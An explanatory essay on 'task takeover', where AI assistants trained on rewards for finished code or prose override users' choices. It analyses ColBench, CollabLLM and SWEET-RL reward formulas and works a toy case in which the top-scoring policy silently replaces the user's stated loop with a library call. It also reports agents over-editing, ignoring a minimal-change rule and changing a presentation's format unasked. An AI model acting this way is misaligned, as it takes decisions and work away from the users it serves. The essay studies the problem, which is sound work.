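# Task takeover by AI assistants rewarded for the finished artifact

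## What it means for an assistant to take over a task

Developers train some of the AI assistants that people use to write code and prose by scoring the finished work. Task takeover is a suspected side effect of this training. An assistant takes over a task when, without the user's consent, it replaces choices the user had made, does work the user had begun, or makes choices or does work the user wanted to handle themselves.

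For example, *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) describes a short Python function whose only fault, an off-by-one boundary, can be repaired by changing one line. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that newer releases have since overtaken, instead deleted five lines and added sixty to check the input, convert between data types, mask missing values and resample a curve. The result passed the same five tests as the one-line repair, and none of those tests required the extra code. Zhu and colleagues use the term "over-editing" for a correct change that alters more of the existing work than the request required.

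That function came from a benchmark, so there was no user to object. Suppose instead that a person wrote it last week, knows its layout and plans to extend it tomorrow. She asked for a fix and now has to read sixty unfamiliar lines before she can continue. The same can happen with prose, when a student asks for smoother sentences and gets back a paragraph that makes a different point. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, gives nearly the same example. In it, a user who asks for better flow in an essay probably does not want radical changes, and an assistant that edits the content has interpreted the request too liberally.

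### The artifact, the score and the user's decisions

The artifact is the thing a conversation sets out to produce, such as a function, a web page or an essay. A terminal success reward is a training score that developers give once, at the end of a conversation, for the quality or correctness of the artifact. In coding, the score can come from a program instead of a human judge. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example, a reward that depends on whether the generated code passes its tests.

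A user decision is a choice about the artifact that the user has stated, shown in their own work or confirmed when asked. The layout of an existing function counts, even if the user never mentioned it. *Agent behavior*, a developer's complaint on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes a more explicit decision: the project's written rules told the agent to change as little as possible. An empty form field kept showing its previous value after loading. Correcting one faulty check would have fixed this in two or three lines, through the mechanism that every other field already used. The agent instead wrote a new helper function of more than fifteen lines. This is one unhappy customer's account, but it makes clear what the user had decided.

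A score can affect such behavior only through training. A language model produces text a small piece at a time, and a very large set of adjustable numbers inside it determines how probable each next piece is. In reinforcement learning, developers let the model attempt a task, score the attempt, and adjust those numbers to make what the model did in high-scoring attempts more probable and what it did in low-scoring attempts less probable. They usually repeat this over many tasks. When Zhu and colleagues trained a model, they had it generate sixteen repairs for each broken program, scored each repair on its test results and the size of the edit, and compared the scores within each group of sixteen.

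The score is a single number that doesn't show which sentence or line earned it. If an assistant dropped the user's chosen method in its third message and the tests passed anyway, training reinforces that choice along with everything else the assistant did in the conversation.

Training of this kind takes a great many conversations. Real people are slow, cost money and would have to put up with an assistant that is not yet any good, so developers often use a simulated user, a second language model that plays the human's part. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes the purpose as improving an assistant before real users meet it. One model writes an opening request, then the simulator and the assistant continue the conversation. *CollabLLM* (2025), a method for training assistants over whole conversations, uses simulated users to play out how a conversation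 might continue after a given reply, and rewards the reply for its estimated effect on what follows. Simulated users and long conversations do not require a terminal reward; *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, for example, scores every turn.

A weakness of replacing real users with simulated ones is that simulated users have nothing at stake. They do not have to maintain a function next week or hand in an essay under their own names. Whether they object to a rewrite depends on how their designers instructed or trained them.

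### Delegation, misreading and mistake

Much of what looks like takeover is something else, and it helps to ask of each case what would have put things right.

In delegation, the user knowingly hands choices or work to the assistant. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, gives an example. A user who has connected ChatGPT to a code editor and turned on automatic code changes asks it to fix a memory leak. The assistant edits the file so that the program releases a temporary image after use, then reports what it did. Although the assistant wrote the entire change, nothing needs correcting, because the user asked for the fix and had chosen to have edits applied automatically. The user also doesn't have to be interested in the details. As Askell and colleagues point out, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how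 to write it.

Delegation, as defined here, is a knowing act, so the user must be aware of handing something over but need not draw up terms. This definition falls between a looser one and a stricter one. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out a task, and observes that people who give an agent vague instructions also hand over much of the say in how it does the work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) requires more, including a transfer of responsibility, clear roles and boundaries, and clarity of intent. A hurried one-line request meets only the looser definition.

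Vague requests also lead to honest misreadings. Tang and colleagues describe a developer who asked whether a page of memes could have pagination. The coding agent built infinite scroll, where new items load as the reader moves down, and called it pagination. The developer then asked how to get to the next page. Until then, the developer had not stated or shown any preference for page buttons, so the agent had no user decision to override. A clearer request or a question from the agent would have settled what the developer meant. If the developer had then insisted on buttons and the agent had kept the scroll, that would have been takeover.

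A plain mistake is also different from taking over a task. Another developer in the same collection asked for more thorough tests. The agent added one that expected a date-handling function to return the year 1961, but the function returned 1936, so the test failed. The developer wanted new tests and left their content to the agent, so the same work done correctly would have satisfied the developer. OpenAI makes the same distinction between misunderstanding a task and making errors in carrying it out.

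Takeover is a problem even when the work is done well. The sixty-line repair passed its tests, and the helper function in the Cursor complaint could have been flawless. In both cases, the assistant could have avoided takeover by leaving the choice to the user or by asking. Under OpenAI's strict rules for agents, an assistant must stay within the scope agreed with the user, even when exceeding it seems to be in the user's best interest, and must seek approval if a wider scope would give a better result.

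Some cases are hard to classify. A developer preparing a presentation asked an agent why slide 2 was showing in landscape. The agent treated the question as a complaint, changed the document's proportions to 4:3 and announced a fix. The developer replied that the whole presentation should be 16:9 landscape. Tang and colleagues label this episode as both acting beyond the request and misreading intent, and both labels fit. People often phrase complaints as questions ("why is the heating off?"), so the agent's reading was not absurd. It is also unclear whether the developer had already chosen the landscape format, or whether it came from the template and the developer decided to keep it only after seeing it changed.

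On balance, this is a takeover caused by a misreading. The developer asked for an explanation without consenting to an edit, and the edit removed something the developer wanted to keep. Whether an action is a takeover depends on what happens to the user's choice, not on why the assistant acted, so an honest misreading can cause one. But a reasonable person could classify the episode as a misreading alone, and that affects any attempt to count takeovers. *Wink* (2026), which describes a system for getting coding agents back on course, uses a single category for changes outside the request, changes that do not match the user's intent and changes that the user must step in to revert. This category is practical for repairing agents, but its total mixes takeovers with misreadings.

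### Decisions, authorship and ownership

So far, this section has described the user's loss as a loss of decisions. Writers in particular tend to talk instead about whether a text is still theirs, which can mean at least two things. Authorship means having made the choices, and produced the expression, that the artifact consists of. Sense of ownership is a person's feeling that the artifact is theirs, which researchers measure by questionnaire. Pierce, Kostova and Dirks, in *The State of Psychological Ownership*, apply the idea to both material and immaterial things, so a person can feel ownership of a text or a plan as well as a car. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) applies it to writing with AI and distinguishes it from legal ownership.

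A novelist might decide every turn of the plot, the order of the scenes and the temper of each character, and have an assistant write all the sentences. She would have half of what authorship requires, because she made every decision but wrote none of the words. Whether she feels that the book is hers is a separate question, and she may not have a clear answer. One writer who used the fiction tool in *TombWriter* (2026) called the result "technically mine" but also said "my voice was lost", because the characters did not speak or act as the writer had imagined.

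Conversely, a student can type nearly all of an essay and still feel that it isn't her own work, because the thesis and outline came from the assistant. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025), on creative writing with AI, reviews earlier work in which ownership depended on where the ideas came from and how writers saw the assistant's part, as well as on how much text they wrote. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) takes its name from users who do not consider themselves the owners of AI-generated text but do not publicly name the AI as its author, a gap that also appears with human ghostwriters.

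The share of words that the assistant wrote cannot measure takeover, since the novelist wrote none of the words and consented to all of it. A questionnaire about ownership is also not enough by itself. A writer may feel that a text is hers even though the assistant reversed three of her decisions without her noticing, and a job applicant may feel no ownership of a cover letter that he was glad to hand over.

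### The causal claim

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, put the suspicion about training plainly. Methods that copy human experts, or that apply reinforcement learning to a reward inferred from people, often push assistants to complete tasks on their own when they should leave important decisions to the person. Tang and colleagues suspect something similar in coding: current rewards may favor correct code and finished tasks, because it is harder to measure whether an agent kept to the developer's limits. These are conjectures about a cause. Applied to terminal success rewards, the claim has three steps:

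1. The reward does not depend on who made the choices in the artifact.
2. Training on that reward therefore favors an assistant that makes the choices itself.
3. The user loses something by it.

Whether a reward depends on who made the choices is the easiest of these steps to check, because it depends only on the scoring rule. The check compares the scores of two conversations that end in the same artifact, one in which the user made the choices and one in which the assistant overrode them. If the scores are equal, the reward under that rule does not depend on who chose. Other rules can score the two conversations differently. *JarvisBench* (2026), a test of assistants that mediate between people and agents, has separate checkpoints for the quality of the deliverable and for alignment with what it calls the user-owned decision. For coding agents, *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) checks for overstepped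 boundaries in code, files and systems that an evaluation of the end result misses.

Rewarding only the finished artifact favors takeover only if takeover makes success more likely. Suppose an assistant is trained on eight conversations about one function. In four it keeps the user's approach, and two of the results pass the tests. In the other four it substitutes its own approach, and three pass. Training strengthens what the assistant did in the five successes and weakens what it did in the three failures, so substitution becomes more likely even though it was never scored. If each approach had passed three times out of four, training would on average favor neither. The same reward would discourage takeover if the user's approach were the better one, or if the assistant could not succeed without asking the user something.

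To settle which of these happens, researchers would have to run an experiment, training copies of one model on the same tasks with different rewards and counting takeovers before and after. Logs of deployed assistants can show that takeover occurs, but not that a terminal reward produced it, since the habit could also come from pretraining text, imitation of expert solutions, human raters who like thorough answers, or a product's built-in instructions. Ellis and colleagues attribute takeover to imitation as well as reinforcement learning, and if they are right, removing the terminal reward would not remove the behavior.

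Finding out what users lose requires studying real people, because a simulated user has nothing to lose. Some losses are practical. Ellis and colleagues describe a programmer who accepts a large block of code and then spends time repairing the one part that rests on a wrong assumption. Other losses are harder to measure in hours, such as when a user can no longer explain a design, doesn't practice a skill, or feels that an essay is no longer hers. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for whether assistants support human agency, uses the philosophical term "sourcehood" for the extent to which a person is the ultimate source of their own actions. An assistant could reduce sourcehood without taking up any of the user's time. A study of harm would have to compare people whose assistant takes over with people whose assistant does not, on outcomes they care about. It would also have to find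 out beforehand what each person wanted to keep, since some users would welcome a rewritten function that others would consider a loss.

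## What a reward for the finished artifact measures and leaves out

Two research groups have published their scoring rules in enough detail to check whether the reward depends on whether the user or the assistant made the choices. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ColBench (Collaborative Agent Benchmark), in which an assistant and a simulated user work together on a Python function or a web page. *CollabLLM* covers documents, code and mathematics, and combines a score for the artifact with scores for the conversation. Both groups wanted assistants that collaborate better and did not design their rewards with takeover in mind.

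### ColBench's hidden tests and reference pages

In ColBench's programming task, the assistant gets a general description of a function, along with its name and inputs. The description leaves out details such as what to do with unusual inputs. The assistant has up to ten rounds to ask a simulated user about these details, and the conversation ends when the assistant submits its code. A program then runs the code on ten tests the assistant has never seen. The reward is 1 if the code passes all ten and 0 otherwise.

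The language model Llama-3.1-70B wrote about 11,000 of these functions, with descriptions and tests, taking its ideas from excerpts of web text rather than from anyone's request. Each function is the reference artifact for its task. The simulated user reads it to answer questions, and the assistant succeeds by reproducing its behavior. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a real collaborator might have only a general idea of the product, but they accept the simplification because a fixed reference makes both the answers and the score more reliable.

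In the web page task, the assistant writes around 100 lines of HTML. CLIP, an image model, converts a picture of the assistant's page and a picture of the reference page into two lists of numbers. The reward, between 0 and 1, is the cosine similarity of the lists, which measures how closely they point in the same direction as vectors. In its instructions, the assistant is also told that it will be judged on the efficiency of the conversation, but the reward doesn't include efficiency.

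Both rules leave out much that a user might care about. The tests run the function and check what it does, so names, layout, length and method affect the score only if they change the result. The sixty-line repair that Zhu and colleagues describe would score the same on these tests as the one-line repair. Two web pages that look the same on screen also get the same score, even if the HTML is tidy in one and tangled in the other.

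SWEET-RL, the training method tested on ColBench, does divide the credit among the assistant's messages. A second model, which has access to the reference, learns to rate each message. But it learns from pairs of conversations ranked by their final reward, so its ratings reflect what tends to lead to success. They don't separately measure whether a message carried out the user's choice or the assistant's.

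### The terms of CollabLLM's reward

*CollabLLM* scores a conversation with a sum of two parts:

R(t, g) ≈ R_ext(t, g) + R_int(t)

Here t is the conversation and g is the user's goal. The first part, the extrinsic reward, scores the artifact:

R_ext(t, g) = S(Extract(t), y_g)

Extract(t) is the final solution or document taken from the conversation, y_g is the reference solution for the goal, and S compares the two. For code, S depends on whether the program passes its tests, and for mathematics, on whether the answer is correct. For documents, S is BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words two texts share. The reference documents are articles from the publishing site Medium, so an assistant scores well when the final document's wording is close to that of an article someone else wrote.

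The second part, the intrinsic reward, scores the conversation:

R_int(t) = −min[λ · TokenCount(t), 1] + R_LLM(t)

TokenCount(t) is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. λ is the penalty per token, set at 0.0005 for code and mathematics and 0.0001 for documents. The "min" limits the total penalty to 1, which a coding conversation reaches at 2,000 tokens. The rate is lower for documents because they vary a lot in length and would often reach the limit at the higher rate. R_LLM(t) is a score from 0 to 1 that another language model gives for qualities such as engagement.

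Suppose a coding conversation takes 1,200 tokens, the program passes its tests and the judge gives 0.5. The reward is 1 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.9. If the program fails its tests, the reward is −0.1.

During training, the researchers apply this formula to simulated continuations of each possible reply. They run three continuations of up to two turns each, and the reply earns the average of their rewards. A question can therefore score well without containing any code, as long as the code written after the answer is good. R_ext fits the definition of a terminal success reward, but the complete formula is broader.

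### Equal scores for unequal conversations

R_ext depends on the conversation only through Extract(t). If two conversations have the same goal and end in the same artifact a, both get S(a, y_g), whatever happened on the way.

A user might want a function that removes duplicate customer records. In one conversation, she decides to group the records in a dictionary and writes the first few lines, and the assistant completes the function as she began it. In another, she starts a version that sorts the records, but the assistant deletes it without asking and writes the dictionary version. If the two final functions are identical, so are their extrinsic rewards. The same holds in ColBench, where the tests run only on the submitted function. Under both rules, the score for the artifact therefore does not depend on who made the choices, which is the first step of the causal claim.

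The score does depend on the choices made. If the reference function keeps the newest of several duplicates and the assistant's keeps the oldest, the tests fail. This gives some protection to decisions that the reference records and the tests check, but an assistant that guesses "newest" gets the same reward as one that asks.

This protection also works only if the user never changes her mind. The developers fix y_g before the conversation starts. If she decides halfway through that she would rather keep the oldest record, the tests will fail an assistant that follows her and pass one that ignores her. Goals often develop during the work in writing, where many people find out what they think by drafting.

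The rest of *CollabLLM*'s formula could score the two conversations about customer records differently, because a judge reading the second might well mark the assistant down for deleting the user's code. But the judging criteria for interactivity are engagement, clarity and understanding of the user's needs, and the top mark goes to an assistant that asks all the relevant questions. Leaving choices or work to the user is not among the criteria, so overriding the user would lower the score only if the judge took "needs" to include a wish to keep one's own code.

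### The cost of the user's own writing

*CollabLLM* describes its token penalty as applying to excessive tokens "that users read and write". Taken literally, this means the user's own writing lowers the reward. A user who types 400 tokens, roughly 300 words, would reduce it by 400 × 0.0005 = 0.2 in a coding conversation and by 0.04 in a document conversation.

Those amounts are large compared with the reward differences used in training. To build its training data, the team ranked alternative replies by reward and labeled the better ones "chosen" and the worse ones "rejected". The average gap between the two groups was 0.287 for code and 0.066 for documents. In both cases, 400 tokens from the user would offset more than half of the gap.

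It is unclear whether the training counted those tokens. TokenCount(t) takes the whole conversation as its input, which suggests that it did, but the token counts in the paper's results include only the text that the assistant generated. The documentation for the released training code, verl's *Recipe* (2025), is a guide to running the method with an open-source training library. It gives a quantity called "token_amount" a weight of −0.0001 but doesn't define whose tokens are covered. The guide's example is a mathematics task, for which the paper's rate is five times as high, so the effect may also differ between versions.

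Even on the literal reading, the penalty does not single out users. A 400-token paragraph lowers the score by the same amount whether the user or the assistant writes it, provided it appears only once. The user's paragraph incurs a larger penalty if the assistant prints the complete document at the end, because the paragraph then appears twice. Text she has already typed is part of every possible continuation of the conversation, so unless the total has reached the ceiling, it lowers the scores of all candidate replies equally and cannot change their order. The penalty could, however, discourage a reply that invites her to write more, such as "Would you like to draft the opening yourself?"

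If only the assistant's tokens count, such an invitation adds little to the count beyond its own words. The token term is therefore an uncertain reason to expect takeover, whereas the formula directly implies that R_ext does not depend on who does the work.

### Users who answer questions but do not write

A reward can favor only behavior that occurs during training, and much of that behavior depends on the simulated user. ColBench's programming user gives brief explanations in ordinary language and, by design, does not write code. The web page user looks at a picture of the assistant's page and describes how it differs from the reference, but cannot answer written questions. Neither user can supply a line of the artifact. The programming user also cannot object to the submitted code, because the conversation is over by then.

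*CollabLLM* uses GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to simulate the user. For writing tasks, the simulated user is instructed to minimize effort and to be vague at first, for example by writing "Please generate an essay on climate change" rather than requesting a 500-word essay with references on the past decade of climate change. It is also given a goal document, a finished text that represents what would satisfy it, and told not to copy from it. It compares the assistant's document with the goal document to decide what to say next, and it can end the conversation once it is satisfied.

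These instructions don't forbid the simulated user from writing a paragraph, but they give it little reason to, because it must save effort, avoid detail and not copy the goal document. They do encourage it to state preferences, such as for short answers in bullet points, and these could conflict with the reward. If the simulated user asks for a bulleted document and the goal document is a flowing article, an assistant that complies will probably share fewer word sequences with the goal document and get a lower BLEU score. It is unknown how often such conflicts arose, but they should be less frequent because the simulated user has access to the goal document.

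A simulated user who asks for a whole essay is delegating, so an assistant that writes it has not taken anything over. The concern is that an assistant trained almost entirely with such users gets little practice in recognizing when other people want to keep a paragraph they wrote. The simulated user also has nothing at stake, so it has no sense of ownership to lose.

### Simulated users modeled on real people

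*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that role-playing simulators behave differently from real customers. A simulator might open with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, whereas a real customer would mention a return and a first name. The simulators also used less accusatory language, so an assistant trained with them can override a user's choice and receive fewer complaints than it would from people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found that most simulators behave alike, so using several does not automatically solve the problem. Combining simulators with complementary behavior did bring the mixture closer to real users.

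In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of simulator affects the trained assistant. They trained copies of one small model with the same reward and changed only the simulated user. One simulator played the role of a user and was told, as in *CollabLLM*, to avoid being too detailed. Another was trained on what people typed in WildChat, a large collection of conversations with chatbots. In a study with 283 participants, people preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the original model 51% of the time, no better than chance, and preferred the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator to the original 58% of the time.

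On a separate automated test, the WildChat simulator's advantage was largest in creative writing, role playing and editing, with no reliable difference in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that tasks with a correct answer depend mostly on problem-solving skill, while open-ended tasks depend on accommodating the user. Their reward came from judges who rated the responses at the end of each conversation, and they did not measure takeover. The experiment shows that the simulated user shapes the assistant, at least for small models, but people can prefer an assistant whether or not it takes over.

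Some newer simulators are much less accommodating. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains its simulated users on human messages and on people's own accounts of why they wrote them. It lists thirteen realistic user behaviors, including adding requirements after the assistant has made progress, ruling out options the assistant's solution relies on, and blaming the assistant for not guessing something the user left out. A user who rules out the assistant's method halfway through is making a decision about the artifact, and the assistant can learn to respect that decision only if the reward takes it into account. A reward with a fixed y_g doesn't, so a more realistic user would only give the assistant more decisions to ignore.

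In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from 351 real sessions in which people and agents made web apps, games, design assets and automated workflows. For each session, they profiled the original user's goal, constraints, preferences, manner and reasons for stopping. The simulated user starts with that person's real opening message and files, and can later attach the person's other uploaded files. It examines the work so far, then asks for changes or accepts it. The paper also describes SWE-Together, which reconstructs software developers' sessions and adapts their feedback to what a new agent does.

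These simulated users can reject work and bring their own material, so they come closer to a person with a stake in the artifact, but they still seldom do the agent's part of the work. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately introduced ten faults into their simulators to test whether existing quality measures would detect them. One fault is a "co-debugger", a simulated user who diagnoses problems and suggests fixes. Counting this as a fault is reasonable in a test of fidelity, because the help goes beyond what the original user did. But a faithful simulator then reproduces the division of labor in its source sessions. People who ask an agent for an entire game may be happy to leave the code to it, and a simulator built from their sessions would not resemble someone editing a function she wrote herself.

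Another of the ten faults is a simulated user who approves work despite errors or missing requirements. Three earlier evaluation methods gave groups of such users higher combined scores than the unaltered groups, although the researchers' new method did detect the fault. A developer who wants simulated users to object to takeover therefore can't rely on a high realism score to show that they will.

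### Six choices in one function

A small example shows what an assistant would learn to do under a reward of this type. A user asks for a function that removes duplicate records and leaves six choices open. Three of them are graded choices, because the hidden tests depend on them:

- what to return when there are no records
- whether names that differ only in capital letters count as the same
- which of several duplicates to keep

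The other three are ungraded: the variable names, the wording of the comments, and the choice between a loop and a library routine.

If the assistant doesn't ask about the three graded choices, it guesses them correctly with probabilities of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.5, respectively. The guesses are independent, and the function's reward is 1 if all three are right and 0 otherwise. Each question lowers the reward by 0.1 and always gets the correct answer. These numbers are invented, but the deduction is plausible because *CollabLLM*'s rate for code deducts 0.1 for 200 tokens. The expected reward is the probability of success minus the total deduction for questions.

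| What the assistant asks about | Chance of success | Cost of questions | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.285 | 0 | 0.285 |
| Which duplicate to keep | 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| Capital letters and which duplicate to keep | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| All three graded choices | 1 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| All six choices | 1 | 0.6 | 0.40 |

The assistant maximizes its reward by asking two questions and making the other four choices alone. The tests check one of those four, but the assistant is already so likely to get it right that asking would raise the chance of success by only 0.05. The other three don't affect the tests, so each question about them would only lower the reward by 0.1. The user may have strong views on comments or libraries, but the reward gives the assistant no incentive to ask.

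Under this policy, the assistant asks the user about the points it is unsure about. This does not look like takeover, and she might be pleased with it. Nothing has gone wrong as long as she doesn't want to make the other four choices.

Now suppose she has said she wants a plain loop, because she can read and maintain one. No test checks for a loop, and a loop that handles every case correctly would pass. But the library routine is slightly more likely to handle an empty set of records as the tests require, which raises the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.96. With the same two questions, the expected reward is 0.75 if the assistant respects her decision and 0.76 if it overrides it. Asking her permission would subtract another 0.1 and leave at most 0.66, so the highest-scoring policy is to use the library without asking.

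The override scores higher here because it is slightly more likely to pass the tests, and the score doesn't count the user's stated choice. If the loop had been the safer method, following her decision would have scored higher.

Her reaction could reverse the result. If each objection adds one exchange and so takes 0.1 off the reward, overriding her no longer raises the expected reward once she objects more than about one time in ten. The design of the simulated user therefore matters as much as the reward. A user who seldom objects rarely triggers this penalty, and ColBench's programming user never does, because it has no turn after the submission.

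The same arithmetic applies to work that the user wants to do herself. Suppose she offers to write the line that compares two names. If the assistant has already asked how she wants to treat capital letters, it can write an equally good line. Waiting for hers doesn't change the chance of success, but the extra exchange lowers the expected reward by 0.1, from 0.75 to 0.65. The assistant therefore does best to get the information from her and write the code itself. Its reward increases when it learns what the user knows, but not when it leaves her some of the choices or the work.

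This conclusion assumes that the user's work is no better than the assistant's. If she knows of an oddity in the shop's data that she can't easily explain, her line might raise the chance of success by more than 0.1, and the assistant would then earn more reward by waiting for it, because of its effect on the tests. As assistants improve, fewer contributions will help that much, and the assistants will also guess better about graded choices, so the best policy will involve fewer questions.

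Asking the same two questions remains the best policy for any penalty per question between 0.05 and about 0.33. Below 0.05, the assistant should ask about all three graded choices. ColBench falls in this range because it has no penalty for questions within its ten rounds. Even then, the assistant gains nothing by asking about the ungraded choices. *CollabLLM*'s judge could change this, since a question about comments or libraries would be worth asking if it raised the judge's score by more than the penalty.

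The guesses don't need to be independent either. If they tended to be right together, the chance of success without questions could rise to at most 0.5, still well below 0.75. A more serious complication is that users sometimes misremember or misunderstand, so their answers can be wrong. If errors in different answers are independent, the two questions remain worthwhile as long as each answer is right about three times in four.

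Finally, the example assumes that training finds the policy with the highest reward. A difference of 0.01 is hard to detect. An experimenter comparing success rates of 0.95 and 0.96 would need about 6,700 conversations of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. ColBench's programming data contains 15,000 conversations covering many different functions, and only some would involve a choice between a loop and a library. An assistant could finish training on this data without learning this particular override. It would be more likely to learn a general habit, such as replacing the user's method with a familiar one, if the habit gave a small advantage across thousands of tasks or a large advantage in a few hundred.

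## When a success reward teaches an assistant to ask questions

When the score depends on something only the user knows, an assistant that asks succeeds more often, and training on success can strengthen the habit of asking. The example of the six choices suggests this, since the assistant earned more by asking about two of them, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 support it. These cases are an exception to the simplest argument against success rewards, which is that an assistant trained on them will stop consulting the user and produce the artifact alone.

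### Asking under a mixed reward

*CollabLLM* trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on simulated conversations and compared the result with the original model, both with and without an instruction to ask clarifying questions. All scores in the table run from 0 to 100, and "interactivity" is another language model's rating of how well the assistant engages the user.

| Model | Document similarity (BLEU) | Document interactivity | Code pass rate | Code interactivity | Math accuracy | Math interactivity |
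|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 46 | 9.3 | 22 | 11.0 | 44 |
| Original, told to ask | 35.0 | 62 | 11.0 | 34 | 12.5 | 46 |
| Trained | 36.8 | 92 | 13.0 | 52 | 16.5 | 60 |

The trained model shown is the most interactive of four versions. Success improved by about four to six points over the original model, while interactivity rose by 16 to 46. Much of this imbalance comes from the training reward, which included a judge's score for interactivity alongside the score for the artifact. A standing instruction also tells the assistant to ask for clarification whenever a message is unclear, so the reward for success was not the only cause of its questions.

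In one coding conversation, a simulated user wanted a function that splits a text file into words with NLTK, a Python library for processing language. The original model wrote the function at once and, without being asked, made it convert the text to lowercase and remove punctuation and common words such as "the". The simulated user objected, but the revised function still failed. The trained model first asked about the choice of tokenizer (the tool that splits the text), error handling and installation, and its function passed every test. The tests checked the function's output, which the unrequested steps changed, so guessing lowered the original model's score.

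The question earned its reward only because the training took later turns into account. When the researchers asked a judge to rate the helpfulness of each first reply, the judge preferred the original model's function, which looked complete. Scoring the first replies for success gave both models zero, since the function was wrong and the other reply contained no function. The question scored much higher once the success score covered simulated continuations of the conversation. However, every reward design they tested that used these continuations also included the interactivity score, so the comparison doesn't show whether rewarding success over simulated continuations would have been enough.

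The habit carried over to a different task, answering questions about short stories. In one story, a child visits the zoo with grandparents and then goes home. "Where did they go when they left?" could refer to leaving the zoo or to the grandparents leaving the child. The original model asked for clarification on 16% of such ambiguous questions, and the version trained on coding conversations did so on 53%. But the trained version also asked for clarification needlessly more often, answering 72% of clear questions directly, compared with 90% for the original.

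The researchers also had 201 people write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. The paper reports a 17.6% increase in user satisfaction, which matches the difference between the 56.9% of participants who rated their document "very good" with the trained model and the 39.3% who did so with the original. The average ratings were closer. According to Microsoft's summary of *CollabLLM*, the trained model beat the better of the two alternatives by 0.12 points out of 10 for document quality and 0.14 for the interaction, and saved about two minutes. One participant praised the assistant for "making you think of things you never thought of", while another complained that it asked for information they had already given.

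The study's design made it easy for questions to help. Participants first made notes on their topic, which the assistant could not see, and were told to reveal them gradually over at least eight exchanges. They were also told not to worry if the conversation departed from their plans. Such departures would have been one of the main things to measure in a study of ownership. This study measured quality, experience and time, so it cannot show whether participants kept control of the text or felt that it was theirs.

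### Asking under success alone

SWEET-RL provides cleaner evidence, because Zhou and colleagues derived its reward entirely from success on ColBench. They also trained two simpler versions of the same model, one to imitate successful conversations and the other on pairs of conversations in which one had scored higher. SWEET-RL also estimated which individual messages had contributed to success. The table gives the share of programming tasks in which the final function passed all ten hidden tests.

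| Assistant | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, answering at once | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after a conversation | 22.4% |
| Trained to imitate successful conversations | 28.2% |
| Trained on pairs of conversations | 34.4% |
| Trained with SWEET-RL | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o, after a conversation | 40.4% |

The first two rows show that the same untrained model succeeded more than three times as often when it could get information by asking the user questions. In such a setting, a success reward gives the assistant a strong reason to consult the user, even without a reward for politeness or engagement. SWEET-RL also did better than the simpler methods on web pages. Its page came closer to the reference than GPT-4o's in 48.2% of tasks, up from 33.8% before training.

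The instructions for the programming task tell every model, in capital letters, to try to ask clarification questions, so the habit of asking did not come from the reward alone. Zhou and colleagues describe the change in behavior from example conversations and do not report how many questions the assistants asked before and after training.

In one example, a simulated user wanted a function that decides whether a government should recognize a tribe. The untrained model asked two rounds of questions, then wrote a function that rejected any tribe already recognized. The model trained with SWEET-RL asked four rounds, and its last question prompted the user to mention that existing recognition should be enough, the rule the untrained model had reversed.

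Yet after consulting the user at length, the trained model left one of the user's conditions out of its final code. The user had said from the start that recognition depended partly on the tribe's ancestry ratio, but could not give the required figure. The assistant considered assuming 0.5, then dropped the condition and told the user that the function didn't use it. This looks more like a weak model's mistake than a learned strategy, since hidden tests could well catch the omission.

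A similar thing happened in a web design conversation in which the user's opening request included a diagonal grid pattern. After two drafts, the trained assistant noted that it had not added the pattern, assumed that the user might want it later and asked for confirmation. Zhou and colleagues say the assistant generally starts with a rough page to get broad feedback and leaves fine edits until the end. This simulated user could not answer written questions, so the drafts took the place of questions, although the feedback on them concerned the reference page rather than the original request.

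An assistant's success rate can also rise without its questions getting better. *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data* (Ghoroghchian, Scoccola and colleagues, 2026) points out that training may improve the assistant's ability to solve the task once it has the information. Training may also teach it to extract details from a simulated user that a real person would not supply. In GPT-4o's conversation about tribes, for instance, ColBench's simulated user gave the exact name of a field in the reference code.

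Ghoroghchian and colleagues separated asking from solving by using one model to ask questions and a second, unchanging model to write database queries. A typical request was "list the top earners", which doesn't specify how many people to list or what counts as earnings. Training the first model improved its questions on all six datasets and the success of the finished queries on five. The training rewarded the questions themselves, for covering the ambiguities efficiently. The results therefore confirm that better questions can raise success, but they don't show that a success reward would have produced those questions.

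### The value of a question

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give a formula for what a question is worth:

V(a | h) = E_o[ max_y E[U(y) | h, a, o] ] − max_y E[U(y) | h]

Here h is the conversation so far, a is a possible question, o is the user's answer, y is the finished result and U is its value to the user. E stands for an average over what the assistant doesn't know. The value of asking is the highest value the assistant can expect to achieve after hearing the answer (the first term) minus the highest it can expect to achieve now (the second).

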